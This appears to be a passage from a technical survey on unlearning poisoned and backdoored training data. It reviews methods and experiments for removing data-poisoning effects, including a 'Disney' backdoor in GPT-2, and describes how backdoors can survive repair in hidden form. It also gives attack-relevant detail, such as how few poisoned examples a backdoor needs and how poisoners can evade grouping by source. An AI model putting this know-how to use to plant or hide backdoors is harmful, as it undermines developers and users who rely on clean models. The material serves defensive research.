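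Checkpoints and shards are useful when the poison is concentrated. If it sits in a fine-tuning dataset, for example, the pretrained model predates all of it, and the developer has to repeat only the post-training. With shards, the developer can assign data by source, so that all 500 images from one contributor go into the same shard. Retraining then takes about a twentieth of the computation of the full run. The poison also does less harm before it is removed, because it affects only one vote in 20.

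Bourtoule and colleagues propose a similar grouping for privacy, putting people who are likely to request deletion into the same small shards, but they warn that this may make the model's predictions less fair. A poisoner can use many accounts to get around grouping by source. The poisoner doesn't need to do anything to get around checkpoints, because the developer's own shuffling of the data spreads the poison across the whole run.

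### Keeping data sources in separate parts

Sharding loses accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Modular training instead builds on a shared model and keeps what each data source adds in a separable part. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a language model trained on public web text. The owner of each further dataset copies some of the model's layers and trains the copy, called an expert, while the original weights stay fixed. A router selects which experts process each piece of text. The owner uses the same data to train the expert's own row of numbers in the router.

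Deleting an expert and its row removes everything the model learned from the dataset that expert was trained on, without retraining. Shi and colleagues built models of up to 37 billion weights, using seven datasets ranging from news to code. The combined experts scored an average of 41% higher than the public model across 31 tasks.

A developer who finds poison in the Reddit data, for example, can therefore drop the Reddit expert, though the model also loses everything else that expert contributed. Dropping experts does not help if the poison is in the public web text, because the shared layers and every expert derive from that text. The open web is also where an outsider can most easily plant poison.

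*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies the idea to post-training, with one expert for each domain. Keeping all shared layers fixed no longer worked, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's behaviour too much. If one domain's data alters the shared layers, deleting that domain's expert removes only part of the data's effect.

One expert per source is also impractical when there are millions of sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead give each source its own random selection of neurons from a common pool. They trained a model with one billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a source. Every layer had 500 neurons that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others, of which each article used 100. The model tends to store facts from a single article in that article's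 neurons, where updates from other articles interfere less, and facts that recur across articles in the always-active neurons. When an article's neurons were switched off, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without the article.

This division may be a weakness when the data is poisoned. If 250 documents all contain the same trigger, it resembles a fact that many articles share, so the backdoor would probably settle in the shared neurons and survive switching off the documents' own neurons. Permanently deleting the documents' own neurons would also be a drastic precaution, because although each document uses only 100 of the 8,000 neurons in the pool, 250 random selections would together cover about 96% of them. Treating a whole publisher as one source avoids this if all the documents came from the same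 publisher.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that other modular methods need only one training run to approximate several models, each trained with different data filtered out. The paper aims to withhold chosen abilities from some users. A developer could undo poisoning this way only if they had divided the data before training in a way that separated the poisoned examples from the rest.

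### Certified removal

For some simple models, a short calculation can replace retraining and still come with a mathematical guarantee. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed this for linear classifiers whose training loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Training finds that point. Without one of the examples, the bowl would have a slightly different shape, and the method estimates where its lowest point would be. If w* stands for the trained weights, Δ for the deleted example's contribution to the gradient there, and H for the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data, the corrected weights are

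w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

This is the calculation behind influence functions, used here to delete an example instead of tracing its effect. It treats the loss as exactly quadratic, which is true for least-squares regression, so there it gives the same weights as retraining. For logistic regression, the corrected weights are slightly off, but the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

Even a small error could reveal that the deleted example had once been in the data. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss during the original training, which shifts its minimum by a random amount. With enough of this noise, an observer can't reliably tell the leftover error from the random shift. The method is then guaranteed to satisfy the inequality with ε and δ from the formal definition of unlearning.

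Each removal adds error, and once the total exceeds a fixed limit, the developer must retrain from scratch. In a test on photographs of scenes, allowing for more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

Poisoned examples may use up the budget quickly. Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped digits required much larger corrections than typical ones, and an attacker can design examples to require large corrections. Removing many examples in one step is also less accurate. The worst-case bound on the error grows with roughly the square of the number removed, so the bound for 500 examples is about 250,000 times the bound for one. Removing them one at a time multiplies the bound by only 500. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that in models with very many features,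 a single corrective step requires so much noise that the rest of the model is damaged, even for one deletion. Two steps require far less noise. A developer who only wants to correct the model's behaviour can leave out the noise, which is meant to hide that the data was ever there.

The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, because their loss has many low points. Retraining without some examples may reach a different one, but the corrective step uses only the shape of the loss near the current weights. The proven limit on the error therefore no longer holds. Guo and colleagues work around this by removing the data's influence only from a network's last layer and training the earlier layers on separate public data. The guarantee does not cover poison in that public data.

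They also tried training the earlier layers with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the model. But the limit loosens as the number of examples grows, so one that is strict for a single example may barely constrain the effect of 500. More recent work, which X cites, gives formal guarantees for neural networks using other mechanisms and assumptions.

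## Approximate unlearning when all the poisoned data is known

Sharding, checkpoints and certified removal save little over full retraining when the poison is scattered through a deep network's training data. A developer who cannot afford to retrain may therefore settle for approximate unlearning. The easiest case is when the developer knows every poisoned example. In the running example, the 500 marked images then form the forget set, whose influence the method should remove, and the other 49,500 form the retain set.

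### How the methods work

The simplest method does not use the forget set at all. The developer continues training on the retain set, so that each step is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient on clean images.

The method assumes that removing 500 of 50,000 images should barely move the minimum of the loss, so a few updates to the old weights should reach the new minimum. But hardly any clean images have a white mark in the corner, so hardly any contradict the link between white corners and airplanes. The method therefore relies on the network forgetting that link once training no longer reinforces it.

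Noisy gradient descent follows the same procedure but adds a random vector to every gradient. The noise gradually obscures any trace the poison left in the weights, and some versions of the method have a formal guarantee. The noise also degrades useful knowledge, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes a way to limit that damage.

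Gradient ascent uses the forget set directly. An early version stored every update during training and later reversed those that involved the forget set. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, tested this version on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The stored updates took up 428 gigabytes, and deleting 1,000 images lowered accuracy from 93% to 69%.

Most researchers now use a simpler version that changes the finished model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the image's label. After training, p is close to 1 for the poisoned images, so the gradient is tiny and the loss rises slowly at first. It rises faster as p falls, and because −log p has no upper limit, the process has no natural stopping point. A network that had never seen the poison would still give a marked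 frog some small probability of being an airplane. The developer doesn't know that probability, and pushing p below it makes the model differ from the baseline in a new way.

Ascent can also redirect a backdoor to another wrong class instead of removing it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes this as a known weakness. If the model classified marked frogs as ships instead of airplanes, the attack success rate would fall to almost zero even though it still misclassified all of them.

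Developers can limit the damage from gradient ascent by stopping it early. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ran gradient ascent on a text summariser, using about 1,000 poisoned examples, for at most 50 steps at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. If summary quality on clean documents fell below 95% of its original level, the program went back to the previous checkpoint. The quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, dropped by less than 0.006.

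Another safeguard is to train on both sets at once. A method called NegGrad+ minimises

β × loss on the retain set − (1 − β) × loss on the forget set,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. It is more stable than pure ascent, but *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) found that it still destroyed a model's abilities as the epochs went by. An epoch is one full pass through the data.

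Some methods change only the last few layers. The developer can retrain these layers on the retain set, starting from either random values or their current ones. This takes little compute, but it leaves the earlier layers unchanged, including any effect the poison had on them.

SCRUB treats the poisoned model as a teacher and trains a copy of it, the student, to imitate it selectively. It measures the difference between their answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when both give every class the same probability. The student minimises

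average of (KL + ordinary loss) on the retain set − average of KL on the forget set.

In the example, the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on ordinary photographs and to differ from them on the marked ones. The forget-set term does not specify which label should replace "airplane", so the correct label has to come from what the network has learned from unmarked photographs of frogs.

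### An experiment with eight methods

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested all seven of these methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (latest revision January 2026). They also tested an eighth, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, on 25,000 IMDb film reviews for 10 epochs.

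The poison made up between 1.5% and 2.5% of the images and came in three forms: indiscriminate poison, targeted poison of the *Witches' Brew* type, and harmless random noise used for measurement. For GPT-2, the researchers used noise and the "Disney" backdoor, which they planted by flipping the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word.

Each method received the complete poison set and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training, which meant ten epochs for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. The researchers call this limit generous, because a tenth of a large training run still takes a lot of computation.

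### How much accuracy the methods recovered

The indiscriminate attack steered training towards weights that the researchers had chosen for their low accuracy. It gives the clearest numbers, because the damage is simply lost test accuracy. With 750 poisoned images, the poisoned network scored 81.67% and the retrained one 89.24%, a loss of 7.57 points. Ten epochs of further training on clean data brought accuracy back up to 87.71%. The share of the loss recovered is therefore

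(87.71 − 81.67) / (89.24 − 81.67) = 6.04 / 7.57 ≈ 80%.

The table gives test accuracy after ten epochs of each method, with the share recovered in brackets where accuracy rose.

| | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.71% (80%) | 87.57% (86%) | 86.69% (87%) |
| SCRUB | 85.48% (50%) | 85.45% (69%) | 84.15% (74%) |
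| Further training of last three layers | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Reset of last three layers | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained baseline | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Four of the six repairs left the network worse than before. After gradient ascent and NegGrad+, its accuracy was no better than random guessing among ten classes, possibly because the attack could change pixel values without limit and extreme inputs can produce extreme gradients. The researchers concede that such an attack may not be realistic, but they allowed it because small poison sets with subtler changes do too little damage to make a useful test.

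Resetting the last layers probably worked poorly partly because the layers were trained too little afterward. Accuracy with 750 poisoned images was still rising by more than two points every two epochs when the budget ran out. The reason further training of the same layers on clean data lowered accuracy by ten points is less clear.

SCRUB recovered between half and three quarters of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisoning, according to figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues, although they write that it completely fails. It may do worse than plain further training because its student model is trained partly to match a teacher model damaged by the poison.

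Further training on clean data recovered 26% of the lost accuracy after two epochs, 55% after four and 80% after ten. The last two epochs added only 0.4 points, so the remaining gap would probably close slowly. The 80% may also overstate the recovery, because the retrained baseline's accuracy rises with more epochs too, from 87.04% at two to 89.24% at ten. In the MUBox tests, a clean ResNet-18 reached about 93%. If the baseline here would also have reached 93% with enough training, the recovery was only 53%.

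Even so, plain further training is a strong option when the problem is low accuracy. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) reached the same conclusion about wrong labels that arise without an attacker. Further training worked well for most kinds of mislabelling when the correct label was one of the available classes. When the mislabelled pictures belonged to none of the classes, bringing the model closer to the retrained baseline could be counterproductive.

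### Measuring leftover influence with planted noise

Test accuracy says little about whether any trace of the poison remains. To measure that, Pawelczyk and colleagues used a test based on the noise they had recorded. After the repair, they take each original image without its noise and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, which gives the direction in which small changes to the picture would raise the loss most. With g for that gradient, ξ for the recorded noise and σ for its standard deviation, the image's score is

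I = (g · ξ) / (σ‖g‖).

If the network never trained on this noise, g is independent of ξ, and the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise shifts the mean to a positive value μ, and perfect unlearning would bring it back to 0. The Gaussian Unlearning Score is the average score over all the noisy images.

An auditor can also use the scores to guess whether the network trained on a particular piece of noise. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of fresh noise, the threshold is 2.33, and the auditor correctly identifies a share 1 − Φ(2.33 − μ) of the planted noise, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 37% for μ = 2, 9% for μ = 1, and 1.7% for μ = 0.2, which is barely above the 1% expected by chance. Averaging the scores over many images gives a more sensitive test. With 750 images, the standard error of the mean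 is 1/√750, or about 0.037, so even a mean of 0.2 is more than five standard errors from zero.

The usual alternative is membership inference, guessing from a model's output whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Researchers often count the unlearning as a success if this method classifies the deleted examples as unseen.

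Most of the eight methods passed a standard membership test but failed the noise test. At low false-alarm rates, the membership test did no better than chance even on a network that had trained on the data, so passing it shows very little. A model can also classify a picture of a frog confidently without having trained on it, because it trained on other pictures of frogs. The noise test avoids this problem because no other picture carries the same noise.

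Other studies have found similar problems with membership tests. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) deleted a random tenth of the data. A common membership test then gave scores of 12.5 for a retrained model and 11.3 for one only trained further on the remaining data, so it barely distinguished the two.

In the MUBox tests, Li and colleagues deleted 1,000 images from one class and compared five versions of membership inference. The version that used only whether the model's answers were correct made one unlearning method, SalUn, look like a complete failure, because it classified none of the deleted images as unseen. The version that used the model's confidence classified 99% of them as unseen. The retrained baseline scored only 7% and 14% on these two versions, so the right target is the baseline's score, not the highest possible one. Another version classified every deleted image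 as unseen even in the original model, which had trained on all of them.

Running an unlearning method for longer can also make the result worse. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), membership inference became more accurate on two datasets as SCRUB ran longer.

Stronger membership tests exist, such as U-LiRA, which *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses and describes as the best available for individual examples. These tests compare the model with many reference models, which can take hundreds or thousands of training runs to produce. The noise test needs one training run, and preparing and scoring the noise takes about half a minute for ResNet-18. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) has since adopted the noise test, with a lower noise level.

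The noise test requires planting noise before training, so developers can use it to evaluate an unlearning method but not to check whether a real attacker's poison is gone. The trace it detects is also harmless, so a method can fail the test even if it has corrected the model's behaviour.

### Targeted poison and backdoors

Poisoning that changes a model's behaviour gives a more practical test of unlearning than looking for a trace in the gradients. *Position* points out that attackers design such poison to affect inputs outside the training set. A method that only stops the model from reproducing the poisoned examples will therefore fail the test.

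None of the eight methods matched retraining in both accuracy and removal of the poison. On ResNet-18, further training on clean data and the two last-layer methods generally preserved accuracy but did little or nothing against the targeted poison or the noise. Gradient ascent removed some of both but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. The results for the targeted poison come from only about 30% of the 100 target photographs, because the attack had failed on the rest and left nothing to unlearn.

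Success on one task did not carry over to another. Noisy gradient descent came closest to removing the noise from ResNet-18 while keeping accuracy high, but it lowered accuracy by about ten points on the film reviews. Resetting the last layers reduced the noise trace in a GPT-2 that chose between two labels, but it failed against the "Disney" backdoor in a GPT-2 that wrote its verdict as text, perhaps because the reset damaged the model's ability to write. SCRUB weakened the noise trace in GPT-2 but did not remove the targeted poison.

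More computation helped only some methods. Noisy gradient descent removed more of the noise when run for more steps, but resetting the last layers did not. Varying the amount of noise poison between 1.5% and 2.5% made no important difference.

### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than ordinary data does, so a short repair cannot move them back far enough. To test this, they kept the inner layers of a clean ResNet-18 fixed and trained only a logistic regression on top, whose loss has a single lowest point. Removing 384 poisoned examples moved the weights much further than removing 384 random clean ones, for both targeted and indiscriminate poison.

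They also suggest that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data does not correct. Linear regression shows how this can happen. For weights w, an input x and a target y, the gradient of the squared error is

2(w · x − y)x,

which is always a multiple of x. Training on clean data can therefore move the weights only along directions in which the clean inputs extend. If poison shifts the weights in a direction at right angles to every clean input, no amount of clean training will shift them back. If the clean inputs vary slightly in that direction, training corrects the error, but slowly.

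The experiment used 10,000 artificial inputs with 1,000 coordinates each. The first 50 coordinates had 10,000 times the variance of the others, so an error in a low-variance coordinate shrinks about 10,000 times more slowly. The researchers added 1,000 examples of indiscriminate poison and found that the clean gradients were nearly at right angles to the necessary correction. As a control, they used 3,200 clean examples whose removal moved the weights equally far, so distance alone could not explain the difference.

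This evidence applies only partly to deep networks. A deep network's gradients depend on features that change during training, so clean data is not confined to a fixed set of directions. The experiment on directions also used indiscriminate poison, the kind that further clean training repaired best in ResNet-18. Clean training recovered 80% or more there, but should have recovered almost nothing if the linear result held.

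The idea fits targeted poison better than indiscriminate poison. An error on one photograph of a bird hardly changes the loss on thousands of ordinary pictures, so training on those pictures provides almost no gradient to correct it. Indiscriminate poison harms performance on ordinary pictures, so clean training directly targets that harm.

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that a method has to use the poisoned examples to remove their effect completely. That may be true, but their results show that using the examples is not enough. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all use them, and none was reliably better than methods that don't.

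### Better results on simpler poison

The MUBox tests gave better results in the same situation, where the developer knows all the poisoned data. Li and colleagues placed a small patch in the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, and labelled them all "airplane". Most methods, including SCRUB, reduced the attack success rate to a low level while keeping clean accuracy high. The retrained baseline had an attack success rate of about 10%, because a tenth of the test images were airplanes.

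There were five exceptions. One, L-CODEC, made the network classify everything as an airplane, which gave 10% accuracy and an attack success rate of nearly 100%. The other four came from a 2023 unlearning competition, and the best of them left an attack success rate of 35%.

Mislabelling gave a different ranking. The researchers swapped labels between pairs of classes in 2,500 or 5,000 images. With 2,500, two of the competition entries that failed against the backdoor were among the five best methods. Several others restored test accuracy, but the network still misclassified the poisoned images. One of these was ℓ1-sparsity, which trains further on clean data with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. With 5,000 swapped labels, it had the best balance of all the methods.

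The type of poison probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier study. All 5,000 images share a single, conspicuous patch, so the forget set directly identifies the link to remove. *Witches' Brew* poison is faint, and its forget set does not contain the photograph it targets. Pawelczyk and colleagues likewise attribute their less favourable results for Selective Synaptic Dampening to more adversarial attacks. The success of ℓ1-sparsity against the patch also fits their idea about directions, because its penalty can shrink weights that clean data does not use and therefore does not correct.

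However, a backdoor with a simple trigger can still be hard to remove. None of the eight methods removed the equally simple "Disney" backdoor from GPT-2. The MUBox tests measured only accuracy and attack success after the repair. They included no attempt to revive the backdoor, so some of the successful methods may only have suppressed it.

When a method works, it is much faster than retraining. For a forget set of 1,000 images, SCRUB took 3% as long as retraining and SalUn took 8%, while L-CODEC took eight times as long.

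### Attempts at stronger methods

Recent work has mostly tried to make unlearning with the forget set more stable. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* discusses Robust Gradient Ascent, a 2026 method that makes gradient ascent more stable but still works by raising the loss and does not directly break the link to the trigger. Another approach treats the backdoor as bad behaviour that the model should learn to avoid, and is less prone to collapse. The paper still uses retraining without the poison as the upper bound on what any method can achieve.

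Earlier checkpoints have not helped the standard methods either. *Unlearning at Scale* restarted training from a checkpoint, but *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tried a shortcut that needs less compute. It applied an unlearning method to an earlier version of a language model, then added a scaled copy of the resulting weight change to the final model. The standard methods typically did worse this way than when applied directly to the final model. The task was to forget facts rather than poison, but the difficulty is similar because a correction calculated for one set of weights may not work for another.

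Testing has also become stricter. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) audits three families of unlearning methods on language models, including SCRUB. It fixes the criteria before the main experiments and tests each trained model separately against all of them, so a failed run is visible even when the average over several runs is good.

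## Correcting a model when only part of the poison is known

Most unlearning methods treat the retain set as clean. If the developer has found only part of the poison, the rest is still in the retain set, and training on that set can teach the model the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues call the task of repairing a model under these conditions corrective unlearning.

### Two measures of success

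Let D be the set of inputs that the poison affects. In the running example, D contains every picture with a white corner, including pictures the network has never seen. If M is the repaired model and y is the true class of an input x, then

corrected accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y, given that x is in D],

retained accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y, given that x is not in D].

A good method reaches a high corrected accuracy at a low identified fraction α. Goel and colleagues suggest comparing methods by the smallest α at which corrected accuracy comes within, say, 90% of the retrained baseline's. The definitions require knowing which inputs belong to D. A targeted attack hides which inputs these are, and an indiscriminate attack affects all inputs, leaving no unaffected ones for measuring retained accuracy.

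When people ask a company to delete their data, the request specifies exactly which examples to remove. The ideal result is a model retrained without those examples, and unlearning is the computational problem of producing it with less computation than retraining. When α is below 1, a model retrained without the known poison would still learn the backdoor from the rest, and a method that perfectly imitated that model would reproduce the backdoor. No amount of computation lets the developer produce the right baseline. The developer has to use a sample of the poison to counter the rest, which makes corrective unlearning partly a statistical problem.

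### Retraining with an incomplete list

Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first was the white-corner backdoor, planted in 1% of the training images. The second was confusion between two similar classes, created by giving half the images in each class the other's label. The classes were cats and dogs on CIFAR-10, where the wrong labels made up 10% of the training set, and maples and oaks on CIFAR-100, where they made up 1%. The researchers varied α from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

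They compared five repairs: retraining from scratch without the identified images, further training of all layers on the retain set, SCRUB, Bad Teacher and Selective Synaptic Dampening. Bad Teacher trains the network to match the outputs of an untrained network on the forget set and those of the original network on the retain set.

Retraining had no effect on the backdoor until the developer had found more than about 80% of the poison. Against class confusion, it helped steadily more as α rose. Further training and SCRUB also did poorly against the backdoor. Bad Teacher failed on both corruptions, which is unsurprising because it teaches the network to answer at random on marked frogs rather than to call them frogs.

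The backdoor result makes sense because a backdoor needs so little poison. If the developer finds 400 of the 500 poisoned images, 100 remain, or about 0.2% of the data. Goel and colleagues also ran the experiment with only 100 poisoned images in total and saw similar trends. More generally, if k poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor and the poison set contains m, retraining cannot work unless α exceeds 1 − k/m. With k = 100, the developer must find more than 80% of the poisoned images when there are 500, and more than 90% when there are 1,000.

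Class confusion behaves differently because the clean data contradicts it. Of the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10, 2,500 carried the label "dog". Once the developer deletes a fraction α of these, the share of the remaining cats with the wrong label is

(1 − α) / (2 − α),

which falls from 50% at the start to 33% at α = 0.5 and 17% at α = 0.8. Each deletion shifts the balance towards the correct label. With the backdoor there is no such balance to shift, because every marked image that remains has the label "airplane", and hardly any clean image has a white corner.

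### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup designed for deletion requests, involves no further training and so cannot relearn the poison. It scores each weight's importance to a set of images by taking the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, squaring it and averaging over the images. A weight is important if small changes to it would strongly affect the loss. SSD calculates this once for the forget set (I_f) and once for the retain set (I_r). If I_f is more than τ times I_r, it shrinks the weight:

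new weight = old weight × min(λ × I_r / I_f, 1).

All other weights stay as they are. The developer chooses τ, which determines how many weights change, and λ, which determines how much they shrink. With λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set shrinks to a fiftieth of its value.

SSD tolerates poison in the retain set because it averages each weight's importance over many images. Suppose the developer has found 50 of the 500 poisoned images, and some weight matters only for poisoned images. Then 450 of the 49,950 images in the retain set are poisoned, so the weight's average importance there is only 1/111 of its importance in the forget set. That difference is still large enough for SSD to shrink the weight.

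In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SSD removed the backdoor's effect when only a tenth of the poison was identified. It took 1.8 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. However, it never improved on the unrepaired network against class confusion, even when every wrong label was identified.

The link between a white corner and "airplane" seems to depend on a few weights that ordinary pictures hardly use. In class confusion, what the network has learned about cats and dogs is probably spread over many weights that correctly labelled pictures also need, so there is no small group to shrink. Histograms of the ratio I_f/I_r support this explanation. For the backdoor, a few weights had ratios of up to about 800, while for class confusion no weight reached 200.

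SSD also damaged the rest of the model. Averaged over all values of α, removing the backdoor with SSD lowered retained accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while none of the other methods lowered it. SSD's results also depended heavily on τ and λ, and for every experiment Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of the two and reported the best.

SCRUB did much better on PCam, a set of tissue images that a classifier must label as cancerous or not. PCam has only two classes, so pushing the model away from its original answer on the forget set pushes it towards the right one. SSD again worked at low α, and retraining again needed most of the poison to be known.

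### Reducing the damage to accuracy

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) traced part of SSD's damage to how Goel and colleagues chose its settings. Goel and colleagues used a rule that favoured settings that changed the network's answer on the most identified images. But about a tenth of the poisoned images really are airplanes, so their label is correct, and changing the network's answer on them necessarily makes it worse at recognising airplanes.

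Potion instead begins by changing very few weights and gradually changes more. It stops when the share of identified images that the network still gives the poisoner's label falls to 20% of its original value. The 20% threshold leaves a margin above the 10% expected from real airplanes. In tests of other thresholds, values below about 10% damaged the network, and values of 50% or more could stop the search before the backdoor was gone.

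Potion also changes the importance score. If SSD wrongly estimates a weight's importance to the retain set as nearly zero, the ratio becomes very large, and SSD shrinks a weight that the network needs. Potion measures how sensitive the length of the network's output vector is to each weight. An earlier variant of SSD used the square of this length, which produces more extreme scores.

Schoepf and colleagues repeated the backdoor tests with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images and averaged the results over all values of α. Potion's accuracy on marked pictures was 93.7% of the retrained baseline's, compared with 83.4% for SSD, 40.7% for retraining after removing only the known poisoned images, and 18.2% for the unrepaired networks. The average loss of general accuracy fell from 5.68 points with SSD to 1.41 with Potion. The new search alone reduced it to 3.76, so the importance score accounts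 for more than half of the improvement.

On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, including its search, and retraining took 141 seconds. A single run of SSD took 4.4 seconds, but trying 50 combinations of settings separately would take longer than retraining.

The method also worked on a vision transformer trained on Imagenette. When the mark was a patch in the corner, the corrected model reached 97% of the baseline's accuracy on marked pictures. It reached 81% when the mark was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, perhaps because the pattern is harder to separate from the picture's content. On the full ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 classes, it reached 71% with the patch.

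Schoepf and colleagues did not test Potion on swapped labels. They argue that a network has to memorise such examples one by one, so the identified and unidentified examples share nothing that a method could remove.

### A method for several kinds of corruption

A developer may not know which kind of corruption they are dealing with. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies corrupted data by regularity, meaning how much the examples have in common, as well as by α. Regularity is low for random wrong labels, medium for confusion between two classes, and high for backdoors. A few leftover backdoor images can teach the network a rule that applies to every marked image, whereas a leftover random label mostly harms the network's answer on that one image.

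Their method, also called REM, accepts that some poison will remain in the training data and tries to control where the network stores it. It has four steps:

1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. Raise the loss on the identified examples, using only the original neurons, until the network no longer gives most of them the corrupted label.
3. Train on the whole dataset to restore general accuracy. Every example passes through all the original neurons and a random selection of the new ones, but the identified poisoned examples all share the same selection. During this step, the method keeps pushing the original neurons away from the corrupted labels.
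4. Delete the new neurons.

The shared selection gives the network an easy place to store the corruption, and the last step removes that place. In a test where half of a backdoor's poison had been identified, the original part of the network at first gave 99% of the poisoned images the poisoner's label. After five epochs, it did so for around 10%, about the rate expected by chance.

The main comparison used 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table shows averages over the three kinds of corruption and ten values of α. The combined score is the average product of the two accuracies, so a method cannot do well by sacrificing one for the other.

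| | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on clean test images | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5% |
| Retraining on the incomplete list | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7% |

Potion's low average comes from the less regular corruptions. Potion keeps changing weights until the network stops outputting the corrupted labels, but no small group of weights stores these labels, so it destroys much of the network before reaching that point. A developer who mistook mislabelled data for backdoored data and used Potion could therefore end up with a worse model than before.

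REM's advantage was smaller on a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers, where it scored 73.3% against 67.1% for gradient ascent. Schoepf and colleagues used the same settings for REM in every test, which matters because a developer with an incomplete list of the poisoned data cannot tune a method against the true answers.

In neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, a corrupted node can also affect its neighbours. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (2024) reports a method for these networks that removed the effect of the manipulation when only 5% of the manipulated data had been identified.

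### Unlearning without the forget set

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, developed a method called RELOAD for companies that want to delete personal data immediately, before they have repaired the model. At the end of training, the company stores the gradient of the total loss over all the data. Because the total loss is a sum over examples, it can later recover the forget set's gradient by subtraction:

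gradient on forget set = stored gradient − gradient on retain set.

RELOAD takes a single step of gradient ascent in this direction. It then resets the weights estimated to be most responsible for the forgotten data and trains the network further on the retain set. This still requires knowing which examples to exclude from the retain set, so the method does not help a developer who has found no poison. A developer repairing a poisoned model also has little reason to delete the poisoned examples, since they are evidence. RELOAD is relevant here mainly because of its results at low α.

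With 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the method achieved high corrected accuracy even when the developer had identified only ten of them. This is surprising because its last step trains on the other 90. One possible reason is that this training is short. The whole repair took about a third as long as retraining.

Removing the backdoor with RELOAD substantially lowered retained accuracy, by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, with little difference between 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images. Correcting confusion between cats and dogs lowered it by only 0.2 to 2.2 points. When removing backdoors, RELOAD preserves accuracy no better than SSD and clearly less well than Potion, which loses 1.41 points on average. Unlike either of them, RELOAD also helps with class confusion.

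### Hidden backdoors after a correction

Corrected accuracy measures only a model's outputs, so a high score does not show whether a method has removed a backdoor or only suppressed it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined this on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the poison identified, using three triggers: a small patch, a noise image blended into each picture and a slight warping of the picture. Retraining without the identified poison left attack success rates of 95%, 100% and 76% respectively. A simplified version of SalUn reduced all three to between 0% and 1.4%.

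They then kept SalUn's inner layers fixed and trained a new output layer. The attack success rate returned to between 79% and 100%, so the inner layers still carried information about the triggers. Such a test needs a clean model for comparison. In a similar test, run alongside the researchers' own last-layer edit, clean networks had rates of 1.5% for the patch and 2.4% for the warp, but 58% for the blended noise. A high rate is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor when the trigger is blended noise.

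### Inferring the rest of the poison

The developer could also use the known poison to find the rest and then retrain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this, and it worked better than their last-layer edit on two of the three triggers, but it required a full retraining.

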